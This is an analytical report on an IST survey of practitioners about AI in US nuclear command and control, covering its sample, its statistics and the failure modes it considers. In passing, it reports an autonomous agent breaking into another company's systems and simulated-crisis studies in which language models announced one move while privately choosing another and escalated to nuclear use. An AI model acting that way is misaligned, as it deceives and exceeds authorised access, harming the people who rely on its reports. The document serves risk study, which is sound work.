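# Mariami Tkeshelashvili's co-authored survey report and the risks of AI in nuclear command and control

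## The survey report, its authors and how it was made

*AI and the Future of National Security*, by Mariami Tkeshelashvili, Ritika Verma and colleagues, is a survey of 111 US national security practitioners on the risks and benefits of advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit think tank, published it in September 2026. Most of its questions concern cyber defense, intelligence, military planning and the pace of AI progress. An optional part deals with nuclear weapons. Its main result is that 50 percent of those who answered find the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications concerning (29 percent "very concerning" and 21 percent "somewhat concerning"), while 21 percent view it positively and 29 percent are neutral or mixed.

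Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and send orders. It includes early-warning satellites and radars, the lines over which a leader confers with commanders, and the radio links to submarines at sea. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, treat it as a "system of systems" with separate parts for warning, decision support and targeting. Its boundaries are not clear-cut, and the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that a review of AI risk should also cover the conventional platforms, intelligence systems and computer networks around the traditional nuclear ones. The United States is now modernizing its NC3, which the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice*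 (2026) calls long overdue, so where to use AI in it is a practical question. The answer affects strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate, because a government that distrusts its warning data or fears losing contact with its forces has a reason to act early.

### The authors and IST's papers on NC3

Tkeshelashvili is director for AI security policy at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), whose press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) names her as the report's lead author. She heads IST's AI Risk Reduction Initiative, which looks for emerging risks in the newest AI models and proposes technical and policy measures against them. Her IST staff profile, *Mariami Tkeshelashvili*, lists earlier work on the security implications of AI, quantum computing and biotechnology at Johns Hopkins University,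 and on transatlantic technology policy at the Center for European Policy Analysis.

In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Steven M. Kelly of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published a report on loss of control, in which an AI departs so far from its authorized limits that a human operator can no longer prevent the results. In the IST interview *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026), they explain that they adopted the intelligence practice of tracking "indications and warning" and defined five levels of severity. Level four begins where operators may start to lose the ability to reverse what has happened.

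The survey is part of the AI Risk Barometer, a project the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced in October 2025. According to *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025), the project aims to learn how national security professionals see the thresholds and timelines for human-level and superhuman AI, the chance of losing control of it, the tools for governing it and the amount of risk worth accepting. The announcement mentions NC3 only as a topic of IST's other work. The nuclear questions are one module in a broader survey.

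Neither Tkeshelashvili nor any of her three co-authors has a biography centered on nuclear weapons. Verma is a cybersecurity professional and an associate for AI security policy at IST. Bridget Williams and Rebecca Ceppas de Castro work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how good those predictions are. Williams, an associate director of research and strategy, is a former medical doctor who is finishing a doctorate on AI and biosecurity policy. Ceppas de Castro is a data analyst with a background in physics.

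IST has also published four papers devoted to AI and NC3, and because they come from the same institute it is easy to credit them to Tkeshelashvili. She is not an author of any of them:

- Wehsener, Reddie, Walker and Reiner wrote the earliest, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), in February 2023. The State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it. It examines risks to strategic stability and proposes confidence-building measures, which are steps short of a treaty that lower the risk of misreading between rivals.
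- Saltini and colleagues published their primer on the NC3 subsystems in July 2025. They had drafted it for a workshop on AI in NC3 that IST held in Washington that April.
- Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, followed in September 2025 with a technical primer for the same workshop, on what counts as "novel" AI in nuclear decision-making.
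- Mishra, Reiner and Randall, in *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*, published the workshop's scenario exercise in October 2025. The exercise document, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), also lists Christian Steins on the design team.

No item in the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) archive of NC3 publications, which runs to February 2026, names Tkeshelashvili. IST's project page, *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, lists five experts (Reiner, Mishra, Brandon Cortino, Catherine Murphy and Rebecca Hersman) and does not include her. In September 2026, Cortino's *IST at STRATCOM* (2026) reported on the nuclear team's discussions of its emerging findings with practitioners at a US Strategic Command symposium. The team's final recommendations are due by late 2026, according to IST's *Meet the Executive Committee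 Members* (2026).

The survey report is evidence about what practitioners believe. For the engineering detail of where AI might enter NC3 and how it might break, the authorities at IST are Mishra, Reiner and their co-authors. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues thank both Mishra and Reiner as contributors, and Reiner, who is IST's chief executive, wrote the foreword with Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general. Any agreement between the survey and the NC3 papers is therefore not fully independent.

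### Design and sample

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the project and was IST's partner in it. FLI is also an advocate, and its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Under IST's standard terms, the authors are solely responsible for the analysis, and the survey report credits the questions to IST, its adjuncts and outside advisers.

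IST began the questionnaire in January 2026 and refined it until March with input from the Forecasting Research Institute, then piloted it internally and with outside experts. It collected answers from April 30 to July 15. The survey had 70 questions (the report's text gives "over 70") and took roughly 30 to 50 minutes, and IST offered respondents $150. Every respondent answered the sections on background, on general risks and timelines, on warfare and on policy. The fourth section was optional. It had separate parts on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons, and people answered only the parts that matched their expertise.

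IST recruited participants through professional networks and let them suggest further names, a method known as snowball sampling. It sent 350 invitations, and just under a third led to a completed survey, 95 online and 16 by interview.

About 87 percent of the respondents serve or have served in the US government, for a median of ten years, and nearly a quarter of that group had 20 years or more. Of those with government experience, 47 percent had worked in the Defense Department, 36 percent in the State Department, 33 percent in the Executive Office of the President and 13 percent in the Energy Department, which includes the national laboratories. The respondents include retired generals and former under secretaries. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes Williams as saying at the launch event that the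 Forecasting Research Institute had found this group very hard to reach in the past. Reaching them counts in the survey's favor. No public list of such people exists from which to draw a random sample.

Only 42 of the 111 participants answered the nuclear part. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe them as "mostly defense and CBRN experts". The press release from the Institute for Security and Technology calls them "42 nuclear and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) experts", omitting both "mostly" and "defense". Just 15 percent of participants listed CBRN expertise. If that figure refers to the whole sample, it is about 17 people, so more than half of the 42 must have come from other fields, mainly defense. Some of them surely know NC3 well, but the survey report does not say how many have worked in it.

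The nuclear part contained at least seven closed questions. They covered:

- the overall view of AI in NC3;
- a ranking of risks;
- the likely effect on deterrence;
- concern about an arms race;
- trust in AI for particular NC3 functions during a crisis;
- the government's readiness;
- arms control.

The survey also had open questions, including one on the best outcome AI might bring. Another question, on red lines including nuclear use, was in the warfare section and so went to the full sample. Its percentages are based on many more people than any in the nuclear section.

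The survey report paraphrases the nuclear questions and does not reprint the questionnaire, so their exact wording is not public. According to the paraphrase, the headline question asked about integrating "current and near-term AI" into NC3. The answer "very concerning" was glossed as "risks clearly outweigh benefits", and "somewhat concerning" as "risks outweigh benefits". These labels combine two judgments, so someone who found the idea worrying but thought the benefits were larger had no obvious answer to choose. The term "AI" is also broad. Current AI includes both a program that sorts radar returns and a chatbot that drafts options for a president, and the headline figure cannot separate opinions about the two.

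Large language models helped to identify themes and disagreements in the open answers, and members of the team then read the full responses to check and refine the results. IST publishes only aggregated figures and unattributed quotations, so an outsider with only the survey report cannot check, for example, whether respondents from the Energy Department were more or less worried than those from the State Department. IST invites researchers who want to collaborate on further analysis to get in touch.

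### How much 42 answers can carry

The headline percentages match 12, 9, 12 and 9 people exactly: 12 very concerned, 9 somewhat concerned, 12 neutral or mixed and 9 positive. If the 42 were a random sample of a large population, the standard error of a percentage, which measures how far it would typically stray from the true value by chance, would be the square root of p(1−p)/n. Here p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. For the concerned half:

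√(0.5 × 0.5 / 42) ≈ 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points.

The usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, about 15 points either way. A finding of 50 percent would then be compatible with 35 to 65 percent in the wider community, so it cannot settle whether a majority is concerned. For a question that all 111 answered, the margin at 50 percent would be about 9 points. Concern leads approval by 29 points, with a margin of about 24. On this generous assumption, it is fairly safe to conclude that concern also leads in the wider community, but the size of that lead remains uncertain.

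The assumption is generous because the respondents were not a random sample. IST chose whom to invite, about two thirds of the invitations produced no completed survey, and the 42 respondents chose to answer the nuclear part. If, for illustration, 40 percent of the wider community were concerned, and concerned people were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to answer, the expected result would be 0.4 × 1.5 / (0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6), or 50 percent. Surveying 42,000 people in the same way would shrink the margin of error but leave this bias unchanged. Snowball recruitment adds another problem, because people tend to recommend colleagues who think as they do, and 42 linked opinions provide less information than 42 independent ones.

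Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call the sample non-representative and warn that it may contain too many people who see AI as an important policy issue or are particularly interested in its risks. That probably inflates concern in the answers to the nuclear questions, though an official installing AI in military systems would also think it important and may well be enthusiastic about it. Shanahan and Reiner are less careful in the foreword, where they write that the sample size was meant to keep the group from being "overly biased in either direction". Sample size cannot prevent that kind of bias.

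The authors list several other limits:

- All respondents were US-based. This matters more for NC3 than for most subjects, because strategic stability depends on what Russian, Chinese and other officials believe as well.
- The answer options appeared in the same order for everyone, which can favor those near the top of a list.
- The people who answered by interview may have given more socially acceptable answers, although the authors doubt that this moved the totals.
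- The number of valid answers varies between questions. The percentages on arms control, for instance, fit 39 respondents and cannot come from 42.

The survey's timing may also have affected its results. Mauro reports that Tkeshelashvili told the launch audience the survey opened just after Anthropic's Claude Mythos model and its Project Glasswing, and closed just before the incident in which an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on July 21, six days after the last answers came in. In the press release, Tkeshelashvili says she is sure that such incidents would have influenced the results. She is probably right about the questions on loss of control. It is harder to guess whether they would have changed opinion on NC3, and finding out would require a second round of the survey.

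## Where AI could be used in warning, decision support and communications

The United States runs its NC3 on about 204 systems and subsystems, by the count that IST's Sylvia Mishra gives in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2025). Information passes through them in a rough order, which Saltini and colleagues trace from the first sensor reading to the final command:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who acts on it |
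|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic warning | Signals from satellites, radars and aircraft | An alert and a track of the suspected missile | Officials at a command center |
| Decision support | Alerts, intelligence reports and the status of US forces | A threat assessment and response options | Senior commanders and the president |
| Adaptive targeting | Target databases, imagery and new intelligence | A revised target list and strike plan | Targeting officers, who approve or reject the changes |
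| Communications | The president's order | An authenticated message | Crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos |

Much of the detail is classified, so Saltini and colleagues worked from open sources and acknowledge that they inferred where AI is already used and where it might be. Some of their examples are systems in use, others are plans officials have announced, and many are their own expectations.

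### Rules and learned models

The oldest automation in NC3 follows rules written by people. A simplified missile-warning rule might raise an alert if an infrared sensor detects heat above a set level and the source then moves along a ballistic path. An engineer can read that rule, work out what it will do with any reading and test it at the threshold. In a learned model, training replaces written rules by adjusting internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Those numbers do not translate into reasons that an engineer could check line by line.

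Mishra and Reiner call a system deterministic if the same input always produces the same output, and they put rule-based programs in this class. They write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. This preference makes sense for equipment that may face only one real attack. There are no records of past nuclear missile attacks on which to train a model or measure its error rate.

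Planners want systems they can inspect, however, and determinism does not guarantee that. A trained neural network gives the same output for the same input if its numbers stay fixed and nothing random enters the calculation, but it is still hard to inspect. Chatbots are also hard to trace, and their output is usually not repeatable because they choose words partly at random. Rules cover only what their writers foresaw, and nobody can write rules that reliably pick out a missile launcher in a cluttered satellite photograph. Mishra and Reiner say deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, gets better results on images, language and acoustic or electromagnetic signals.

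Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that deterministic, traceable models might earn survey respondents' trust, but several respondents said that generative models could not. One objected that with a large language model "you have to check EVERYTHING they put out", and others thought there would be no time for such checks in a nuclear crisis.

Mishra and Reiner meant to cover only narrow AI, over the five years to about 2030. They left out superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all domains. The survey respondents' median guess for the arrival of human-level AI is 2032, so many of them expect it soon after that period. The limit to narrow AI is also hard to keep to, because in their introduction Mishra and Reiner forecast teams of AI agents that plan, reason through many steps and work with minimal supervision. Such agents would be much broader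 than the task-specific tools Mishra and Reiner find in NC3 today.

### Strategic warning

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile, ground radars track it, and aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry fill gaps in the coverage. Software raises an alert if the signals exceed preset thresholds. In the US system, according to Saltini and colleagues, an alert requires at least two independent kinds of sensor to detect the threat, a rule called dual phenomenology. The alert goes to a hub such as the National Military Command Center, where officials check it against other sources before deciding what to do.

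Warning is the best-documented use of AI in NC3, if rule-based software counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner count it, and describe rule-based AI that identifies a launch and its trajectory and passes the result to human operators for validation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, calls existing warning systems semi-automated and treats AI as something that could still improve how they process, verify and present information. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as AI, but it matters because Mishra and Reiner also write that AI has been integral to nuclear operations for decades, which a reader could easily take to mean learned models.

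Pathfinder is a more modern tool used by the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US and Canadian command that warns of attack from the air and space. More than 300 military, commercial and government sensors feed data into it. This data used to sit in separate systems, so operators could not see it all together. Pathfinder combines it in one shared display, which operators use to assess threats faster. Mishra and Reiner present Pathfinder as an example of machine learning, relying on a March 2021 news article. They give no figures for how much time it saves or how often it is wrong.

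Officials want to add still more sources. Before Richard Correll took charge of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for nuclear operations, he gave written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He said that adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning system was cost-effective and would make warnings more accurate. He did not mention AI in that answer, but each new source gives people more data to reconcile. According to the committee's questions, STRATCOM is responsible for the integrity of the warning system, while US Space Command has the sensors and the system that fuses their data. Under this awkward division, an AI fusion tool could belong to one command while another had to vouch for its results.

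Saltini and colleagues expect learned models to go further by spotting unusual patterns over time, telling warheads from decoys and reducing false alarms. Their evidence is mostly general. For example, they cite a paper on electrical grid equipment to support the claim that AI can combine data from many sensors faster. Missile warning would add another difficulty, because satellite and radar data processed by the same model would no longer provide two fully separate confirmations.

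### Decision support

After an alert, software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and remaining flight time, because people could not do the arithmetic fast enough while the missile is in flight. It also compares the tracks with intelligence databases. Other programs continuously record the readiness of US forces, list response options and their consequences, and compose the authenticated launch message once a human has decided. Saltini and colleagues describe all of this as existing automation.

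An expert system would do part of an adviser's work. It has a knowledge base, which holds facts and specialists' experience, and an inference engine, which applies rules to the case. Given a missile track, a launch site and a list of announced tests, for example, it could conclude that the launch matches a scheduled test and show which rules it used. A commander would then decide whether to accept that conclusion. Mishra and Reiner consider such programs well suited to nuclear command because they are predictable. They write that expert systems already deployed there have improved performance and can speed up decisions, but they name no such system and give no measurements. They also describe expert systems as improving with experience, which could make them less predictable, since a program that keeps learning may later respond differently to the same input.

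Using AI to produce summaries is closer to an official plan. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor at STRATCOM, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was central to modernizing NC3. Saltini and colleagues write that he wanted it to collect and process data, share information quickly with allies and support decisions. AI would turn large streams of surveillance data into a single picture of the situation, which commanders would get much faster than they do now.

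Using AI to generate options is further off. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend courses of action and contingency plans within moments, and Mishra and Reiner foresee teams of agents that generate and compare several in seconds. A human makes the final choice in both forecasts, but the program that drafts the options determines what a president can choose from, and a president with a few minutes is unlikely to ask what was left out. AI summaries can also leave things out, though the problem is milder.

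Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. They point to OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with the US nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. This is weak evidence for AI in NC3, because neither company's work puts a model in a command center. OpenAI's models were for research, and Anthropic's project evaluated its model's performance and risks in the nuclear domain.

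### Adaptive targeting

Adaptive targeting is the revision of strike plans as circumstances change. It starts from databases of possible targets, which are updated with data from satellites, drones and ground sensors. A computer vision program trained on labelled images could search new photographs for objects that resemble a mobile missile launcher and mark them for an analyst. Another program could rank the targets by threat, importance and current position, and propose which submarine or bomber should cover each. Targeting officers would see the ranking alongside the data used to produce it, and could change or reject the ranking. After a strike, new images would go into the database so planners could assess the damage and revise the plan again.

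Saltini and colleagues rank nuclear planning behind warning and decision support as a place for AI, and there is little evidence that anyone uses AI for it. They note that the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" among the essential functions of NC3, but planners can adapt a plan without AI. They also say that AI-assisted targeting is already happening in combat, citing Ukraine and Israel. Those are conventional wars, in which commanders can learn from one strike before ordering the next. Mishra and Reiner write that computer vision provides real-time monitoring of mobile launchers and nuclear submarines, but they cite an article on open-source tools for tracking submarines, which is better evidence of what outside analysts can do than of what STRATCOM does.

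### Communications

A launch order has to reach crews who may be submerged or under attack. About ten very-low-frequency transmitters around the world broadcast one-way messages that submarines can receive below the surface. If an enemy destroyed the command centers on land, E-6B Mercury aircraft could receive and rebroadcast the order.

The simplest use of AI here is maintenance. A model uses records of past breakdowns and current readings from a transmitter or relay to estimate which part is likely to fail, and a technician then inspects or replaces it. If the model is wrong, the usual result is an unnecessary repair or a missed fault that routine checks might still catch. Mishra and Reiner include such fault prediction among AI's historical uses in NC3, again without naming a particular system.

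AI language tools could translate or summarize diplomatic messages, intelligence reports and other text, or flag changes in a rival's wording that might signal a new alert level. Diplomats and intelligence analysts would act on the output, and a mistranslated message between two governments in a crisis could do far more harm than a needless repair. Mishra and Reiner write that such tools "could be and often are" used for this purpose, but that phrase doesn't specify how widely they are used today.

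The IST papers contain little about communications in general. Saltini and colleagues give the subject one short passage, arguing that AI can keep orders moving along different pathways during an attack faster than people can. They do not explain how a program would choose a route or what would happen if it chose badly. According to Mishra's interview, they concentrated on warning, decision support and targeting because they expected the most AI and the greatest risk there. Their most specific example is a Navy data link that BAE Systems is developing to share surveillance data and commands between ships, aircraft and unmanned vehicles. They think its next version will probably include AI, but acknowledge that BAE Systems does not mention it.

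The omission is unfortunate, because 73 percent of practitioners in the survey's warfare section named cyber defense and network resilience as a top military opportunity for AI. That question covered military networks in general, not just NC3.

### The human in the loop

US commanders have taken the same position for several years. In 2024, Cotton said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. STRATCOM's 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner reproduce, said that AI would remain subordinate to human authority and that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons.

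The word "informing" makes the promise broader than a ban on automated launch, since it should also cover the warnings and assessments that reach the president. But the statement does not define "in the loop". An officer who spends an hour questioning an assessment and one who has ten seconds to approve it could both qualify. STRATCOM also said in the statement that it still had a gap to bridge before it could adopt AI and machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that learned models had seen only limited use there by early 2025.

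The command has kept AI on its agenda under Correll. Salem reports in *STRATCOM* that Correll told the command's 2026 Deterrence Symposium that the Pentagon was modernizing NC3 while integrating AI and autonomous systems. The published summary of his remarks does not repeat the promise to keep a human in the loop. In their foreword to the survey report, however, Shanahan and Reiner write that policy still bars AI from launch decisions, even as AI enters the sensing, warning and decision-support layers. They add that the boundary between nuclear and non-nuclear is increasingly blurred.

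Many NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, so an AI tool installed for ordinary surveillance can end up supplying data for a nuclear decision. Even a president who decides alone relies on what the warning, decision support and communications systems report. The Federation of American Scientists paper on NC3 argues that modernization should integrate AI in ways that ensure meaningful human control and preserve strategic stability, which goes beyond a rule about launch. Mishra says the main debate is now about how far integration should go and what meaningful control consists of.

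### The benefits respondents see

In their open answers, respondents to the nuclear part of the survey said that AI's clearest benefit would be better monitoring, warning and situational awareness. Asked about the most significant positive outcome, they named the verification of limits on nuclear weapons. One respondent hoped that improved global monitoring would make it possible to ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. A program that searches seismic records for a secret test can take days, and experts can debate the result, while a program that looks for incoming missiles has only minutes.

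Respondents advised testing first, moving at a deliberate pace and beginning with low-risk functions. "AI is not monolithic," one of them wrote. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents' trust in current AI during a nuclear crisis is limited to "protective functions" and collapses for command authority. Some wanted less restraint and urged the national laboratories to build AI capability that would "enhance all activities."

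The survey report does not list low-risk functions. Fault prediction and routine network maintenance would be sensible places to start using AI, because mistakes there would do less harm. Warning is among the functions where respondents expect AI to help most, but it would be a poor place to start because an error there could set off the accidental escalation they most fear.

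## How AI could fail in nuclear command and control

When respondents to the nuclear part of the survey ranked AI-related risks, 62 percent put erroneous or ambiguous AI-assisted warning in their top three. The same share included automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) under time pressure. Limited transparency followed at 52 percent. If all 42 people answered, those shares are 26, 26 and 22 respondents, so limited transparency trailed the top two risks by only four people.

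In describing the warning risk, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues refer to "strategic warning" in their summary but "recommendations" in their detailed finding. These are different failures. A false warning misinforms a president, but a recommendation can be bad even when the facts behind it are correct. The 62 percent could refer to either failure or both.

### False and ambiguous warnings

An AI model could cause a false warning by mistaking a space launch for a missile attack. Officers at a command center would check other sensors, but if those were unclear, they might still report a probable attack, because waiting could use up most of the president's time to respond. The president might then order bombers into the air as a precaution. A rival government, unaware of the error, would see only the bombers and could raise its own alert level, which the American officers might take as confirmation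 of the warning. If the model instead gave an ambiguous output, such as a 40 percent chance of an attack, the president would have to decide what probability justifies acting.

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate system would produce mostly false alarms. The following example is illustrative, and its numbers do not describe any real system. Suppose the probability of an attack is one in a million on any given day, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is the chance of a true alarm divided by the chance of any alarm:

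(0.000001 × 0.99) / (0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent.

If engineers used AI to cut false alarms tenfold, to one day in 100,000, the chance that an alarm was real would rise considerably, but only to about 9 percent.

The improvement would also mean that operators see fewer false alarms. The original system would raise one about once in 27 years, so an officer who served for 20 years would have a roughly even chance of seeing one. With the better system, that chance falls to about 7 percent. Most officers would never see a false alarm, so they might trust an alarm far more than its 9 percent chance of being real justifies.

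A second sensor helps much more if its errors are independent of the first's. If two sensors each had the original error rates and their false alarms were unrelated, an alarm from both on the same day would be real about 99 percent of the time. But if one false alarm in 100 affected both sensors, perhaps because the same AI model processed their data, the figure would drop to about 49 percent.

### Automation bias under time pressure

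Whether a false alarm leads to escalation depends on the people who receive it. An officer who has ten minutes and has never known the system to be wrong may skip the check that would expose the error. Officials further up have even less time and no access to the raw data. An alert that began as a moderate probability of attack could reach the president as a plain statement that missiles are on their way.

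By contrast, players in an earlier exercise expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine sources. For their 2023 Institute for Security and Technology study, Wehsener, Reddie, Walker and Reiner asked participants to act as national security advisers in a crisis involving four fictional countries. The game added AI in stages. Players first considered whether to bring AI into NC3 and how to respond to an adversary that tried to match or outdo them. Later rounds combined the data streams, fed them into a decision-support algorithm, subjected that algorithm to attack and finally added targeting.

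Wehsener and her co-authors give no figure for the size of that gap and suggest it as a subject for further study, so this is an early, qualitative result. They acknowledge that the results would probably have been very different if the players had all been decision makers with little AI background. The players included technical AI researchers, whose questions may have made the others more skeptical.

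People can distrust AI systems in an exercise and still trust them too much in a real crisis. The players had time to argue about unfamiliar, fictional systems, whereas automation bias is a worry when people use familiar tools in a hurry. The players raised this worry too, warning that decision makers might overestimate the accuracy of a system's outputs. They were willing to leave many of the systems on during the simulated crisis to test them, although some were not comfortable using the results. An adviser who only means to test a system still sees its output, and may find it hard to ignore when time is short.

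The survey respondents can distrust AI themselves and still fear automation bias, because that fear is largely a prediction about how other people will behave. Neither the survey nor the exercise tested this prediction. Testing it would require giving officers a system with a known error rate, letting them get used to it, and then measuring how often they accept its mistakes under time pressure.

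Distrusting an AI system can also be dangerous. Wehsener and her co-authors report a concern that policymakers might mistrust a system when it is correct and trust it when it is wrong. A leader who dismisses a true warning loses time to protect forces and communications. A government that no longer believes its sensors may assume the worst about its rival.

### Limited transparency

Suppose a model reports an attack with 97 percent confidence but gives no reasons. The duty officer cannot tell whether it detected rocket plumes or reacted to a flaw in the satellite feed. A human analyst could answer follow-up questions, but here the officer can only accept or reject the warning. Accepting a false warning could lead to a needless alert or worse, and rejecting a correct one could delay the response to a real attack.

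Some players in the 2023 exercise argued that decision makers have learned how much to doubt human intelligence but not how much to doubt an algorithm. Others replied that people may overestimate the accuracy of human intelligence too. The technical and policy participants also meant different things by "explainability". To AI researchers, it is a set of methods, still limited, for examining how a model reached its output. Policymakers often meant that an expert could describe the model's reasoning to them. In a crisis, an adviser could therefore assure a president that a system is explainable when nobody present can explain why it issued an alert.

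The danger also depends on how officers use the output. One technical expert in the exercise distinguished between using an algorithm to generate hypotheses and using it to verify them. Officers who treat a suspected launch flagged by the algorithm as a hypothesis still look for other evidence, but they stop looking if they treat the output as verification.

Leaders may not know that AI contributed to what they are reading. Shanahan, who co-wrote the survey's foreword, argues in his Arms Control Association article that text from generative AI can pass from non-nuclear work into nuclear planning, sometimes without attribution. If the staff do not know that anyone used a model, the president cannot ask them how reliable it is.

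### Adversarial manipulation

In their written findings, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give scores for only the three highest-ranked nuclear risks. They give none for adversarial manipulation, the deliberate corruption of a system's data or inputs, or for brittleness, a system's tendency to fail abruptly on unfamiliar inputs. They write that the dominant fears were of flawed machine judgment and over-reliance on it, "not sabotage".

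The players in the 2023 exercise took sabotage more seriously. They had major fears about data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from or receives. An attacker might insert false launch signatures so that the model reports an attack that is not happening, or teach it to ignore a real one. Wehsener and her co-authors describe two possible results:

- **Inadvertent escalation.** Leaders believe the corrupted output and raise the alert level or prepare to strike.
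- **Decision paralysis.** Leaders suspect tampering but cannot tell which data are false, so they stop trusting all of it and cannot decide.

Even without a successful attack, a credible rumor of one could cause paralysis. Combining data streams makes the problem worse because one corrupted source can cast doubt on all the combined data. Some players suggested going back to the last trusted dataset but questioned whether this was technically feasible. It would be even harder during a missile's flight. Paralysis can also lead to escalation. Wehsener and her co-authors warn that attacks on data could make command and communications systems less credible, increasing pressure on commanders to use their weapons before they lose them.

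Isolating a network from the internet protects it only partially. The 2023 study cites Stuxnet, malware that reached Iranian nuclear equipment on an isolated network, and recommends that planners assume an attacker has already got in. An attacker could also bypass the warning system. Shanahan describes fabricated audio or video of a leader's statements, and disinformation written by language models to distort the indicators that warning analysts watch.

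### Brittleness

In the survey's foreword, Shanahan and Reiner write that military algorithms have failed where the data is dirtiest, where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. A nuclear crisis combines all three conditions, and a warning model that worked well for years on peacetime data might start making far more errors just as leaders expect an attack. This could happen if a rival jams satellites, moves its launchers and fires conventional missiles in patterns the model has never processed.

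In the illustrative warning system, if a crisis raised the probability of attack to one in 1,000 per day and the original false-alarm rate stayed the same, an alarm would be real about 91 percent of the time. If unfamiliar conditions also raised false alarms to one day in 100, that figure would fall back to about 9 percent. Officers would probably not know that the error rate had changed, and could act as if an alarm were still 91 percent likely to be real.

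In a September 2025 article, Shanahan calls current language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He also warns that a small error can spread through linked systems and grow as other models build on it. These are an experienced officer's judgments rather than experimental results, and they predate two large tests of how language models handle nuclear crises.

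### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of fictional nuclear superpowers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

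The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the model had chosen. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The 95 percent in the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, meaning threats and alerts. The article also quotes Payne's figure for tactical use, which happens to be the same.

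GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

These numbers are weak evidence of how often a president with an AI adviser would use nuclear weapons. The models played leaders, with no human to accept or reject their choices, and no people played the same games for comparison. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that had escalated more gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game.

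The experiment is more informative about testing, since a planner who had seen only the games without deadlines would have considered GPT-5.2 restrained. It is also relevant to one respondent's fear that leaders will be overconfident in using AI to predict an adversary. In one game, Claude was far ahead near the deadline and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and won. An AI adviser that made the same mistake could tell a president that a rival was about to back down.

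The models' written reasoning also did not make their choices predictable. In games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but did not act on that assessment, so an official who read only the explanation would have predicted the wrong choice.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing decision support with *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

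Payne's 95 percent figure is higher partly because it counts games instead of single answers. His games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it. The rewards for escalation and the back-and-forth of a long crisis may explain much of the remaining difference.

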